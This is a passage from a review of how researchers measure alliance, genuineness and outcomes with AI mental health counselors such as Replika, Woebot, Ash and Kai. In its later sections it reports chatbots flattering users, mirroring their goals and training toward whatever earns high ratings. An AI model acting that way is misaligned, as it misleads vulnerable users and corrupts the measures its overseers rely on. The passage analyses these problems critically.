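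Four factors make up pragmatic authenticity:

- whether the institution behind the program is trustworthy, for example in how it handles private data
- whether the program itself is reliable, fair and open about how it works
- how intelligent it is and seems
- how human it seems

The first factor would have been useful to the Replika users, since it covers the conduct of companies like Luka.

Geld tested only the last factor. Ten students and thirteen academics in related fields talked to ChatGPT-4o in its voice mode and asked for advice on three invented problems about health, relationships and work. They then rated how human and likeable it seemed and how strongly they felt the presence of another being. They also rated its authenticity on five pairs of opposites, such as truthful or deceptive and coherent or confused.

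The five word pairs had an alpha of .38, which implies an average correlation of about .11 between them. Geld dropped the pair "authorized or unauthorized", and alpha rose to .61, still low for a scale that should measure one thing. Human-likeness and authenticity then had a rank correlation of .67, but with 23 people, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from roughly .35 to .85.

Everyone talked to the same agent, so the experiment can't show that making a program more human would make it seem more authentic. Likeability had the strongest link with authenticity (.70), but people who liked the voice may have rated it higher on everything. Three of the four remaining pairs are about whether the program is truthful, consistent and coherent, so the scale is closer to measuring trust than genuineness in Gelso's sense. Pragmatic authenticity may well be a good goal for designers, but it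 doesn't answer Herbener and Damholdt's question of what users can conclude about themselves when a program is kind to them.

### Three meanings of "realistic"

Some of this disagreement comes from the word "realistic", which researchers use in three senses. In Gelso's sense, a relationship is realistic when the client sees the counselor accurately. In research on chatbots and robots, an agent is realistic when it seems human. A session is realistic when it resembles real counseling, which is roughly what users rated when they compared Therabot to a real therapist. Herbener and Damholdt cite a study in which trained therapists could not reliably tell conversations led by a human therapist from those led by an AI. That is evidence that the sessions were realistic, but the therapists were judging conversations and had no relationship with the counselor.

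| Case | User sees the counselor accurately | Counselor seems human | Resembles real counseling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user takes a fluent AI counselor for a person | No | Yes | Probably |
| Maya knows that her counselor is a language model | Yes | Fairly, in its replies | Partly, since it keeps returning to breathing exercises |
| A Woebot user enjoys its jokes about being a robot | Yes | No | Partly |
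| A client adores a human therapist as a sage | No | Yes | Yes |

The user in the first row would give the program the highest possible score for seeming human but would completely fail Gelso's test of realism. If a team reported only that users found the counselor "very realistic", readers might mistake this deception for a strong real relationship.

The Real Relationship Inventory would not necessarily detect the mistake. This user would probably agree strongly with the item about understanding the therapist as a person, which Maya could have answered either way, and so get the highest score on it. The client who adores a therapist as a sage would make the same error, but a human therapist can fill in their own form as a check. With a program, researchers need to ask users questions that have correct answers, such as whether a person writes the replies, whether the counselor remembers last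 week's session and who can read the conversation.

Mistakes of this kind also come in degrees. The Replika user who thought an AI could not lie knew it was an AI. Almost all the users in that study had felt, at least once, as though they were talking to a human. All of them would have been counted as accurate if the only question were whether the counselor is a program.

### A program that is open about being one

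Genuineness in Gelso's sense rules out putting on a front, so an honest program might seem to qualify. It could tell users at the start that it is a language model without feelings about them, name the company that runs it, and avoid phrases that imply otherwise. It could honestly say "That sounds exhausting," which is a judgment about the user's situation, but not "I've been worrying about you since Tuesday." Woebot did part of this by presenting itself as a robot, although its robot friends were fictional. Lopez Torres recommends that designers regularly remind users of a companion's technological origins, because users can value it as a machine.

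The best argument for calling an AI counselor genuine, if it is open about what it is, is that it puts on no front and a user who believes its description of itself sees it accurately. That accurate perception would meet Gelso's criterion of realism.

The best objection to calling an AI counselor genuine because it is open about being an AI is that genuineness requires more than not putting up a front. Rogers's congruent therapist has feelings and does not disguise them, but a program without feelings has nothing to disguise or reveal. A self-help book is openly a book, yet nobody says that it is being genuine with them. Yirmiya and Fonagy want AI systems to be explicit about their limits, but they also think that relationships feel less authentic when people are conscious of talking to an AI. If they are right, an AI counselor should seem less genuine each time it reminds people what it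 is.

Users also have reason to doubt what a program says about itself. When Katz asked ChatGPT about its soothing manner, it replied, "My goal is to be helpful, not habit-forming." He was skeptical because he had watched his clients keep returning to it. Developers shape a program's statements about itself just as they shape its sympathetic ones, so users need another source of information about what it is and what it is for.

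A program can be open and honest with a client but can't care about them. Therapists have used "genuine" to mean both honesty and caring, and the questionnaires contain items on each. An open program could reasonably score well on Barrett-Lennard's item about giving a wrong impression, but it should score badly on the Real Relationship Inventory's item about liking the real client. A combined total would hide this difference.

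### Where the two views make different predictions

| Comparison | If clients need a counselor who could really care | If perceived genuineness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| The same praise from a program and from a person | The program's praise does less for the client's self-worth | No difference, provided that the client finds both sincere |
| Users who do and don't think of the program as having a mind | Those who do benefit more | Users who value it as a machine can benefit just as much |
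| Clients with and without a history of troubled relationships | Those with such a history lose more when a program replaces a therapist | Both groups do as well with a program they find genuine |
| The same users over several months | The program's warmth seems increasingly hollow | It can seem more authentic as users build a shared history with it |
| Users' other relationships, months later | Little improvement | As much improvement as after human therapy |

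The first comparison is close to experiments that label the same messages as coming from an AI or a human. A proper test of Herbener and Damholdt's reasoning would also have to measure how people feel about themselves afterward. Their argument applies much more to praise and acceptance than to advice, so a breathing exercise should work about equally well whether an AI or a human suggests it. If a program's exercises helped as little as its praise, doubts about its credibility would be a likelier explanation than its lack of genuineness.

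Comparing users who attribute a mind to a program with users who don't would be misleading, because lonely people may be more likely to see a mind in it and may also have more to gain. Researchers could instead randomly assign people to a more or a less humanlike version, as the MIT team did with Laura. The sociable Laura seemed to care about users, but this did not lead them to exercise more. That is mild evidence against the idea that perceived care improves results, although exercise is a poor test of a theory about self-worth. Herbener and Damholdt point out that experiments with programs may avoid an old ethical problem, which is that researchers cannot deliberately give clients a cold human therapist.

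The prediction about troubled relationships has the clearest practical use. Herbener and Damholdt advise against AI counselors for people whose recovery may depend on the relationship itself. Yirmiya and Fonagy worry most about trauma survivors, who can be both deeply mistrustful and too ready to believe. Testing the prediction would take a large trial. If half the participants had a history of troubled relationships, detecting a difference in effect between the two halves would take about four times as many people as detecting an equally large effect in the whole group.

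The evidence on whether AI counselors seem less genuine over time is mixed. *Empathy and the Human-Moment Gaps of AI Chatbots* (2026) proposes that stock phrases such as "I am sorry to hear that" may comfort users at first but seem inauthentic later. Of the 20 Replika users, 16 kept their companions after pandemic restrictions eased. All 16 used the app less, but half said the relationship was as significant as before. Luka changed the app during the same period, so it's unclear from their reports whether any decline came from fading novelty or a worse product.

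Researchers could also compare an agreeable counselor with one that questions the user's account, admits its mistakes and returns to them later, using the same language model and exercises for both. If mirroring is the main limit on current chatbots, the challenging version should lead to more lasting change. If Yirmiya and Fonagy are right that repair takes two minds, the challenging version should do little better than the agreeable one.

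## Whether the scores measure an alliance

Suppose a man uses an AI counselor for a week and rates it 4.2 out of 5 on the WAI-SR. He may have a working alliance with it, but he could also give that rating because he is pleased that the app is free and easy to use, is still enjoying the novelty, or tends to agree with most statements on a form.

Researchers disagree about how much of a typical score comes from each source. The team behind Woebot took its high bond scores as evidence of a bond. Brünahl thinks that with current programs a bond score is better understood as "perceived alignment", and that agreement on tasks is mostly compliance. The disagreement matters for improving AI counselors, because making an app faster may raise its alliance score without adding any of the qualities associated with better results in human therapy.

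Because every WAI-SR statement is worded positively, someone who chooses the top answer throughout scores the maximum of 60. The Real Relationship Inventory includes reversed statements, so someone answering the same way would score 88 out of 120. That is still close to the average for clients of human therapists, but a researcher could spot the contradictory answers.

### How often researchers check

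A 2023 scoping review covered 32 studies that tested mental health chatbots. The studies used 203 instruments to measure outcomes, 150 of which appeared in only one study. Researchers cited no evidence of validity for 107 of the 203, and they had created or adapted 95 of those 107 for their own studies. These counts include symptom scales and technical measures, so they don't show what share of alliance questionnaires lacked such evidence. But replacing "therapist" with a chatbot's name is also an adaptation, and evidence for the original questionnaire may not apply to the new version.

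Akbarzadeh and Akbarzadeh (2026) use the term "construct transport" in the title of their scoping review of chatbot research, *Beyond Alliance Scores*. The term fits how researchers adapted the WAI-SR in *Effectiveness of a Web-based and Mobile Therapy Chatbot*, a trial of a Polish chatbot called Fido. They translated the questionnaire from English to Polish and had the Polish translated back to check that the meaning had survived. They then reworded the phrases about human-led therapy to apply to a chatbot. This second change has no equivalent of back-translation, so its effect on the meaning is harder to check.

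Gong, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-based Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, reviewed 132 studies and classified what researchers measured. They put working alliance under user experience, beside usability and engagement. This grouping makes sense for designers, but it also makes it easy to treat alliance as one more sign that people like the product. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* found that most trials didn't measure alliance directly and reported satisfaction or usability instead. One exception, a trial of a chatbot called XiaoE, used its own alliance items and found higher scores for the chatbot than for an e-book. More studies should include an e-book group, because its scores show how high alliance ratings can go without any conversation.

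Most of the studies were also too small to test their questionnaires. Of the 126 that used questionnaires or scales, 87 had fewer than 100 participants and only four had more than 1,000. The average was 533 participants, or about 249 without the largest study, which had 36,070. Gong and colleagues found that researchers relied on scales developed in Western countries and did little to adapt them to other cultures. They searched for studies in May and June 2024, before the Therabot results came out.

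### Whether an item works the same way for both

When two groups of people complete the same questionnaire, measurement invariance means that people with equally strong alliances give the same answers, on average, whichever group they are in. A simple model of how someone answers one item is

answer = τ + λ × alliance + error

where alliance is 0 for an average relationship and 1 for a relationship one standard deviation stronger. The intercept, τ, is the answer that people with an average alliance give. The slope, λ, is how much the answer rises as the alliance gets stronger. An item is invariant if both numbers are the same for clients of human therapists and users of AI counselors.

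One item asks whether the client believes that the counselor likes them. Suppose that people with an average alliance would answer 3.9 about a human therapist but 3.1 about a program (τ), because many users doubt that a program can like anyone, and that an alliance one standard deviation stronger raises either answer by 0.6 (λ). A client and a user whose alliances are both one standard deviation above average would then answer 4.5 and 3.7. If all four bond items had the same gap, the user's mean on the WAI-SR would be about 0.27 lower than the client's despite an equally strong alliance, which is more than the difference between Clare's average and Therabot's.

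The slope can differ as well. If users think a program is nice to everyone, they may give nearly the same answer to this item whether they get on with it well or badly. The item would then add almost the same amount to every user's score. Researchers need equal slopes to compare how alliance relates to other things in the two groups. To compare average scores, they also need equal intercepts.

To test for this, researchers fit the model to both groups and check whether the fit gets noticeably worse when they require the slopes, and then the intercepts, to be equal across groups. If only a few items fail, they can let those differ and compare the groups on the rest. The app studies couldn't include this test because they took their human therapy scores from other publications. A trial like Limbic's, which had both kinds of counselor, could supply the questionnaire responses, but it would need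 several times as many people in each group.

The test also can't detect a bias that affects every item equally, because it only finds items that behave differently from the others. If users rate a program half a point higher on every item because they had expected so little of it, the analysis will attribute the difference to a stronger alliance.

Chatbot studies, like many studies of human therapy, also change the answer scale. In *Can chatbots help to motivate smoking cessation*, people rated a chatbot called Roby on the twelve WAI-SR statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree), whereas the standard form runs from "seldom" to "always". A smoker who found Roby's suggestions useful now and then would answer "sometimes" on the standard form, which scores 2, but might mildly agree on Roby's version, which scores 4. *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a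 GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, a trial of a chatbot for relationship problems, used six alliance items with answers from 1 (not at all) to 6 (completely). These changes are reasonable, since "always" is an odd thing to say about one conversation, but they mean the averages can't be compared with those from human therapy.

### Whether alliance is more than satisfaction

A questionnaire has discriminant validity if its scores don't correlate too strongly with scores for something else. Suppose 200 users rate their counselor on two alliance questionnaires and one satisfaction questionnaire. If the alliance questionnaires correlate at .80 with each other and at .45 with satisfaction, they share something that the satisfaction questionnaire doesn't measure. If all three correlate at .80, it is hard to justify saying that two of them measure alliance rather than satisfaction.

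Taylor and colleagues hold that alliance with an app is distinct from satisfaction with it, which researchers measure by asking about things like attractiveness and ease of use. The distinction is reasonable, but users may not make it when they fill in a questionnaire. In the Amanda trial, people also rated the chatbot's therapeutic skills on 17 items. The researchers found that the items formed a single group, except for one, which they dropped. People probably formed one overall impression and applied it to each question, though Amanda may have been equally good at every skill.

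*Like a Therapist, But Not (2026)* has the most direct evidence, although it comes from Reddit posts rather than questionnaires. The researchers classified posts about using AI for mental health by whether the writer and the AI seemed aligned on tasks and goals, whether their bond was strong or weak, and whether the writer felt positive or negative about this use of AI. They measured associations between these classifications with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

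| Part of the alliance | Association with positive or negative feeling (V) |
|---|---|
| Task | .93 |
| Goal | .79 |
| Bond | .12 |
| Overall | .95 |

The overall figure is inflated, because it leaves out mixed cases and compares posts where all three parts were good with posts where all three were bad. The figures for task and goal aren't inflated in this way, and on Reddit those were the parts hardest to tell apart from simply approving of the AI. This makes sense, since a person who says the AI is working on the right problem in the right way is more or less saying that it helps. Yet defenders of the questionnaires consider goal and task the safest items to use with software, since they are about the work.

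Bond, the part of the alliance that critics doubt most, was nearly independent of approval. Some people described a strong bond but were unhappy about it, often mentioning addiction or emotional dependence. So a high bond score doesn't just reflect satisfaction, and it isn't always a good sign. However, the researchers inferred both alliance and approval from the same short post, and a cheerful tone probably makes every part of the alliance look stronger.

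An experiment could separate alliance from satisfaction more clearly by giving half the users a version that holds the same conversation but replies slowly and occasionally crashes. Satisfaction should fall sharply, while scores on a good measure of alliance should fall much less. The MIT team's experiment with Laura did roughly the reverse, changing her manner but keeping the service the same.

### What users mean by their answers

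Researchers can use statistics to detect that an item behaves oddly, but they usually have to ask people to find out why. In one common kind of interview, a person reads each item aloud, chooses an answer and explains it. Three people might all give Roby a 4 for "I feel that Roby appreciates me" for different reasons. One remembers that Roby thanked her for being honest. Another felt better after the conversation and marked everything high. The third reasons that a program built to be encouraging must, in a sense, appreciate its users. Only the first answered the question as its writers meant it, and no analysis of the scores would identify her.

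Such interviews are especially useful for finding items that don't fit what a program does. The Fido team decided from its own knowledge of the chatbot that the goal and task items were less relevant, because users set their own goals and tasks as they go along. It therefore reported the bond average as well as the total. The usual worry is instead that the bond items don't suit software. Which items apply seems to depend as much on the program's design as on the fact that it is software.

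### Psychiatrists who marked every item "not applicable"

Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem on a larger scale in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*. An intake is a first interview, in which a psychiatrist takes a history and works out a likely diagnosis. The researchers, most of them at Google, compared two versions of the language model Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Both had the same instructions, but only one had practiced on simulated patients, with training that favored whatever an automated grader scored highly in each interview.

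Thirty-two psychiatrists played the patients by text chat, in 60 scenarios that included depression, psychosis, substance use and physical illnesses that resemble mental ones. The same psychiatrist played each scenario twice, once with each version, at least 48 hours apart and without knowing which was which. Fifteen other psychiatrists then graded the 120 transcripts. They scored the trained version higher in 46 of the 60 pairs.

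After each conversation, the psychiatrist who had played the patient completed the WAI-SR and three other questionnaires. They could mark any WAI-SR item as not applicable, and in 50 of the 120 conversations they marked all twelve that way. Only 21 of the 60 pairs had usable scores for both versions, and in those the trained version averaged 2.45 and the untrained one 2.48 (p = .75). Schmidgall and colleagues rightly call the comparison inconclusive, because with 21 pairs the study had about a 50% chance of missing a difference as large as those on some of the other questionnaires.

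Tiredness is an unlikely explanation, because the psychiatrists filled in the WAI-SR first and completed the later questionnaires at high rates. On the later questionnaires, they rated the trained version as more empathetic (3.39 against 2.89 out of 5) and credited it with 82 percent of the good habits on a communication checklist, against 65 percent for the untrained version. The trained version also scored slightly higher on a general patient questionnaire, but the difference could have been due to chance. Schmidgall and colleagues interpret these results as better communication, and don't claim that the trained version built a stronger alliance.

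The researchers think the psychiatrists rejected the WAI-SR because its items are about agreed goals and continuing work, and a single diagnostic interview has little of either. The psychiatrists' written comments support this explanation. It would apply equally to an interview by a human psychiatrist, and since the study didn't include one, the rejected items aren't evidence against AI counselors in particular.

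But the kind of meeting can't be the whole explanation. Seventy conversations had at least one scored item, and the 21 usable pairs account for 42 of them. If a pair was usable whenever both conversations had a scored item, the other 28 come from pairs in which a psychiatrist scored at least one item for one version and rejected every item for the other, even though the patient and the kind of meeting were the same. Perhaps length mattered, since the trained version took a median of 60 turns per interview and the untrained version took 8. Or perhaps the psychiatrists were unsure whether the items applied and decided differently on different days.

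A second measure in the study with "alliance" in its name gave a very different result. An automated grader scored both versions on interviews with simulated patients, and the largest gain was in its category for alliance and communication, which included agreement on goals and tasks. That score rose from .321 to .827 out of 1. However, the grader belonged to the same model family as the one that had scored the practice interviews, so the trained version had in effect practiced for it. The psychiatrists who read the human transcripts scored the trained version higher on all 18 clinical skills, but the gain in fostering a relationship with the patient was the only one that could easily have been chance.

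Psychiatrists know what the WAI-SR is for and were able to say that it didn't fit. The usual form doesn't offer that answer, so a user who finds an item meaningless has to skip it or choose a number. A 3 chosen out of confusion looks the same as a 3 chosen after careful thought.

### Why a therapy norm is a poor yardstick

Researchers usually interpret an app's average score by comparing it with a published average from human therapy, as Beatty and colleagues did with Wysa. This comparison could mislead even if every item worked the same way in both settings.

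Alliance scores may depend partly on who answers the survey. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* surveyed people who had used chatbots for that purpose. About 80 percent (218 participants) found the conversations rather or very helpful, and only four found them unhelpful. The average score on the Digital Working Alliance Inventory was 29.1 out of 42, and people with higher scores used chatbots more often. People who tried a chatbot once and hated it have little reason to answer such a survey.

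Dropout can then raise the average score by changing who is left to take the survey. Suppose that 100 people install an app, and that 60 of them would rate their alliance with it at 4.0 and 40 at 2.5, for an average of 3.4. Before the survey appears, 30 of the people who would rate it at 2.5 and 10 of the others stop opening the app. The 60 who remain have an average of 3.75, although nobody's opinion has changed. Taylor and colleagues cite a review of 93 mental health apps in which only 3.3 percent of users were still opening the app after 30 days. Clients leave human therapists too, which raises therapy norms in the same way, but there is no reason to expect the two effects to be equal.

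The stage of treatment also differs, as it did between Woebot's users and the therapy clients they were compared with. By the fifth session, when the man called his thought diary silly, a client has had time to be bored, challenged or let down, but most users on the third day of an app have not. The right comparison is with early ratings of human therapists, which might be higher or lower than later ones.

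A fair comparison would randomly assign people to a therapist or a program, give everyone the same form on the same day, and follow up with those who had left. Schmidgall and colleagues went further than random assignment by having each person rate both versions of the program, which removes differences between people. Comparing two versions of one program is also much easier than comparing a program with a therapist, because most of the biases described here would affect both versions about equally.

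### Faults that human questionnaires share

Supporters of the questionnaires can fairly reply that alliance questionnaires in human therapy have never met these standards either. Patients of human therapists have also used them to report satisfaction, and the WAI exists in dozens of versions. The Real Relationship Inventory correlates almost as strongly with clients' ratings of session quality as with the WAI-SR, which is weak evidence of discriminant validity. *Observing the Working Alliance in Videoconferencing Psychotherapy for Alcohol Addiction* reports that clients also rate the alliance higher than their therapists do, both in person and by video. If researchers rejected every questionnaire that also measures something else, they would lose most of what they know about the alliance in human therapy.

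This is a good reason to keep the AI scores, but it doesn't justify comparing them with the human scores, because a shared fault cancels out only if it is the same size in both. The human scores also have separate support, since hundreds of studies have linked them to how clients fare. A therapist therefore has reason to take a client's low rating seriously, even if it partly measures satisfaction.

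Some faults in these scores have no real counterpart in human therapy. A client may misjudge whether a therapist likes them, but they know what the question means. Users who agree completely about what a program is can still give opposite answers, as Maya might have, because they interpret the question differently. There is also no therapist whose rating of the relationship could be compared with the user's.

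Flattery is another difference between therapists and programs, mostly of degree. Some therapists flatter their clients, but developers can train a program on thousands of conversations until it says whatever earns the best ratings. The reward for the intake model included points for relationship building and for agreement on goals and tasks, but it gave much more weight to diagnosis and management. If a developer used alliance ratings as the main reward, the scores would rise whether or not the alliances improved, and the questionnaire would no longer be much use for checking that program.

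A therapist's style may drift over the years, but a company can also replace the model behind an AI counselor overnight and without notice, as Replika's users discovered when their companions' personalities changed. An average alliance score therefore applies to only one version of a program, and a published score may describe a version that is no longer available.

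## Whether a stronger alliance score goes with better results

Researchers trust alliance questionnaires in human therapy largely because clients with higher scores tend to do better (the pooled correlation is about .28). Similar evidence could justify using the scores with AI counselors, even if users interpret some of the items oddly. If people who rate a program highly in its first weeks are reliably doing better two months later, the rating is useful regardless of what it measures.

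Few studies have checked whether a stronger alliance score goes with better results. In *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention*, Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues (2026) note that the Therabot team had alliance scores but did not explore this link. Schläpfer's team looked for it in CanRelax, an app that teaches relaxation to adults with cancer. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed users of Ash, a language model trained for conversations about mental health. In the largest study, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (JAMA Network Open, April 2026), Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues ran a trial of Kai, an AI counselor that people message through an ordinary chat app.

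| Program | People who used it | Alliance rating | Symptom rating | Link between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CanRelax | 117 adults with cancer | Week 4 | Week 10 | −.18 |
| Ash | 305 adults with depression or anxiety | Week 2 | Week 6 | About −.30 for depression, −.33 for anxiety |
| Kai | 336 students | Probably week 12 | Week 12 | −.18, by way of how much they used Kai |

The figures are negative because a stronger alliance went with lower symptom scores.

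### CanRelax

CanRelax users choose their own exercises, and a scripted conversational agent called Lumy coaches them once a week. In week 4 they completed a version of the WAI-SR in which the task and goal items were about the app and the bond items were about Lumy. In week 10 they rated their anxiety and depression, which the researchers combined into a distress score from 0 to 45. The average score had fallen from 16.2 at the start to 11.9.

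The −.18 is a partial correlation, meaning the link that remains after adjusting for users' initial distress, sex, age and hopes for the app. Its confidence interval runs from −.35 to zero, so the true link could be anywhere from zero to somewhat stronger than in human therapy. Squaring −.18 gives about 3 percent of the variance, a little less than the 5 percent that Schläpfer and colleagues mention.

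Users gave Lumy an average score of 4.04 out of 5 for bond but only 2.79 for task. The task (−.20) and goal (−.19) scores had slightly stronger links with later distress than the total score did, while the link for bond was weaker (−.10) and could have been chance. Schläpfer and colleagues cite earlier studies of online programs that found the same pattern. A developer who publishes only the bond average may therefore be publishing the score least related to results.

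The evidence for this ranking is weak, though. A sample of 117 is too small to establish that −.20 and −.10 really differ, and at least a quarter of the users gave Lumy the maximum bond score, which leaves less variation in bond scores to correlate with other measures.

### Ash

Slingshot AI, the company that makes Ash, collected the data, and two of the study's four authors work there. Users came through advertisements on Meta. The study included only those who scored at least 10 on a depression or anxiety questionnaire and completed at least one follow-up. The WAI-SR had an alpha of .96, which implies an average correlation of about .67 between items, so users who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others.

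Hull and colleagues report coefficients of −0.16 for depression and −0.15 for anxiety, which seem to be in points rather than standard deviations. If so, a user whose alliance total was 10 points higher in week 2 would have a depression score about 1.6 points lower in week 6, on a scale that goes up to 27. The week 2 alliance scores explained 9 percent of the variance in depression and 11 percent in anxiety, about as much as in human therapy.

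The researchers also grouped users by how their symptoms, activity and social support changed over ten weeks. In week 2, average alliance with Ash was 3.5 among the 147 people who barely changed, 3.8 among the 129 who improved gradually and 4.4 among the 29 who improved rapidly. The group that barely changed was nearly half the sample, and its average was still above the 3.45 that Schäfer and colleagues counted as high for Clare.

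The rapid improvers' average symptoms had already fallen below the clinical threshold by week 2, when they rated the alliance. Their high scores, which look like the best evidence for the alliance, may therefore be a result of feeling better. The study also had no control group, and people often look for help when they feel worst, so some of them would have improved without Ash.

### Kai

Shoshani and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to Kai, weekly group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, anxiety on a 21-point scale was about 2.2 points lower in the Kai group than in either other group.

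Students in this trial rated their alliance with Kai on 15 items about warmth, empathy and professionalism, adapted from the Counselor Rating Scale rather than the WAI, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The items seem to cover how kind and competent a counselor is, but they leave out agreement on goals and tasks, the parts that did best with CanRelax.

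The trial's abstract gives a β of −0.58 for the association between alliance and symptom improvement. A β is the change in one measure, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in another. ReachMD's more detailed account gives −0.58 as the link between use and improvement, and 0.31 as the link between alliance and use. It reports the product of the two, −0.18, as the indirect link from alliance to symptoms through use, so quoting −0.58 for alliance overstates its link to symptoms in the model about threefold. Anat Shoshani, who led the trial and is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai, describes the same path in HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*: "Alliance predicted engagement, and engagement predicted symptom improvement."

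The order of events is also unclear. Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that the students completed surveys at the start, after 12 weeks and three months later. They couldn't rate Kai before using it, so unless there was another survey, they rated it after the 12 weeks of use that the rating is supposed to predict. A student who had messaged Kai every day and felt calmer would naturally call it warm.

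Another of the trial's results makes it doubtful that the alliance produced the benefit. Shoshani says that users rated Kai about as warm and competent as the other students rated their human group therapists. But group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety. If similar ratings went with such different results, something else about Kai probably made the difference, such as being available at any hour.

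### Other explanations for the link

Early relief could also explain part of the CanRelax result. The researchers correctly measured the alliance before the outcome, by six weeks, but they didn't adjust for how distressed users were in week 4. Someone who had calmed down by week 3 might rate the app well and still be calm in week 10. Schläpfer and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that in human therapy the alliance predicts outcome even after adjusting for early improvement.

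In all three studies, the same person also rated both the alliance and their own symptoms. Suppose a tendency to answer cheerfully accounts for 10 percent of the variance in both alliance scores and symptom scores. That alone would produce a correlation of −.10, more than half of the CanRelax figure. Adjusting for initial distress removes some of this, because a cheerful person will have answered the first questionnaire cheerfully too, but it doesn't remove the effect of a good mood on the day of the ratings.

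Dropout could make the link between alliance and results look weaker or stronger than it is. In the CanRelax study, 160 of 277 possible participants didn't provide enough data to analyze. Schläpfer and colleagues think that many of these had a poor alliance and little benefit, in which case the study underestimates the link. But some people leave because they are better. Of the Ash users who stopped before week 6, 22 percent had already improved. If such people had only a middling alliance, leaving them out would make the link look stronger than it is.

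In a study of 212 outpatients of 42 human therapists, Coyne (2021) found, as Baldwin, Wampold and Imel had, that therapists with stronger average alliances had clients who improved more, but that differences in alliance among one therapist's clients did not go with improvement. All the Ash users had the same counselor, so the differences between their scores resemble differences among one therapist's clients. The comparison isn't exact, because a program adapts to each user more than a therapist can. Still, to learn whether a program's alliance matters, researchers would have to compare many programs, as these studies compared many therapists.

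### Studies that could show more

The simplest improvement is to rate both alliance and symptoms several times. Researchers can then test whether the alliance in week 2 predicts later changes in symptoms, and whether early changes in symptoms predict later alliance. *A large-scale evaluation of therapeutic alliance and symptom trajectories*, by Wu, Wickham and colleagues, had suitable data from 14,951 clients in a program that combined human therapy with digital material, who rated their symptoms weekly and the alliance at every other session. Hull and colleagues could run a basic version of this test on their existing data by adjusting for each user's symptoms in week 2.

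Repeated ratings also allow researchers to compare people with themselves. If a user usually rates a counselor at 3.2 but gives it 4.0 in week 5, researchers can check whether the user does better than usual in week 6. Stable traits such as cheerfulness or a supportive family cannot produce the result, because they don't change from week to week. *Anna vs. Judith*, a randomized comparison of two AI-delivered therapies for social anxiety, collected the kind of data this needs, with weekly alliance and symptom ratings for four weeks.

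Neither design rules out a third factor that changes from week to week, such as a new job. To rule one out, researchers would have to randomly assign people to versions of a counselor that differ only in features meant to build the alliance, as the MIT team did with Laura.

Such a trial would have to be very large. Suppose that a feature raises the alliance by 0.3 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of alliance improves symptoms by 0.2 standard deviations. The feature would improve symptoms by only 0.06 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that. The MIT team had 60 people in its two Laura groups, so its failure to find more exercise with the sociable Laura is weak evidence against an effect of this size. A company with as many registered users as Woebot had could run the trial. But even if the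 feature improved symptoms, it might do so directly rather than through the alliance. Memory, for example, might help by reminding users which exercise worked last time.

### Bond, use and benefit

The evidence links a stronger alliance somewhat more consistently with heavier use of a program than with getting better. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of 349 people in Belgium who mostly used ChatGPT, alliance scores correlated with frequency of use at .26 in the general public and .36 among psychology students. They correlated with the length of conversations only among the students. The survey asked whether people found the chatbot helpful but did not measure whether their mental health improved. About half of the students found it helpful, but fewer than one in five would recommend it to others.

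Researchers at the University of Sussex studied feedback from about 4,000 users of Wysa (Health Tech World, *AI therapy works best when patients feel emotionally connected to chatbot*, 2025). They describe a loop in which users confide in the app, feel grateful and safe from judgment, notice changes such as more confidence, and confide again. Some users called the app a friend, and occasionally a partner. The researchers concluded that therapy was "more successful" when users felt emotionally close to the app. But if the closeness and the success both come from users' own feedback, this evidence has the same weakness as the questionnaires and also lacks any measure of symptoms.

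The amount of use is a poor measure of benefit, partly because studies count use differently. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care* notes that some count logins and others count completed modules. The link between use and benefit also varies. In the pilot study *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, feeling understood was associated with improvement, but the amount of use was not. Some participants said they used the app mainly to get paid, which may have hidden a real link between use and improvement.

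Less use can be a good sign, so minutes of use alone can be misleading. Ash users spent an average of 248 minutes with it in the first two weeks and 57 minutes in weeks 7 to 10, and on average their symptoms stayed lower.

More use can also be a sign of loneliness. In *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), which appears to cover nearly the same students as the JAMA Network Open trial, the loneliest users wrote about 2,490 words a week to Kai, and the least lonely wrote about 1,220. The loneliest also had larger reductions in anxiety over the 12-week program, which the researchers attribute to their heavier use. But the researchers warn that a strong attachment to a chatbot may deepen loneliness over time or make people less keen to seek human company.

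Some of Kai's users may already have been relying on it in place of other help. Three-quarters wanted to keep using it after the trial, and Dolan reports that Kai users became less likely to say they intended to seek therapy. They may have recovered, or they may have been postponing help they still needed. Ash's users reported spending time with people outside their household more often, up from 1.4 to 2.2 times a week after six weeks, but there was no control group to show whether Ash caused the increase. Measures like these would help show whether a bond supports a person's life or replaces part of it.

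### Raising the score by agreeing

An AI counselor can make users feel close to it by telling them they are right. Runyu Shi, one of the Sussex researchers, warned that users may become "stuck in a self-fulfilling loop" because the chatbot does not challenge dangerous ideas. In the Belgian survey, 11 percent of the general public reported negative experiences, and flattery was among the complaints. But a few respondents said they used the chatbot partly because it was compliant. Of the 111 respondents who were in treatment at the time, 71 had not told their therapist about these conversations, so the therapist could not question what the chatbot had said.

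An AI counselor can raise its score on the WAI-SR's goal statements through what Brünahl calls goal mirroring, and on its bond statements through flattery. The closest the scale comes to rewarding disagreement is a task item about gaining new ways of looking at one's problem.

The developer of Maya's counselor could raise her low goal score by having it help her weigh whether to resign, or by having it endorse whatever she was inclined to do that evening. After the second change, she might resign in anger and still give the counselor a 5.

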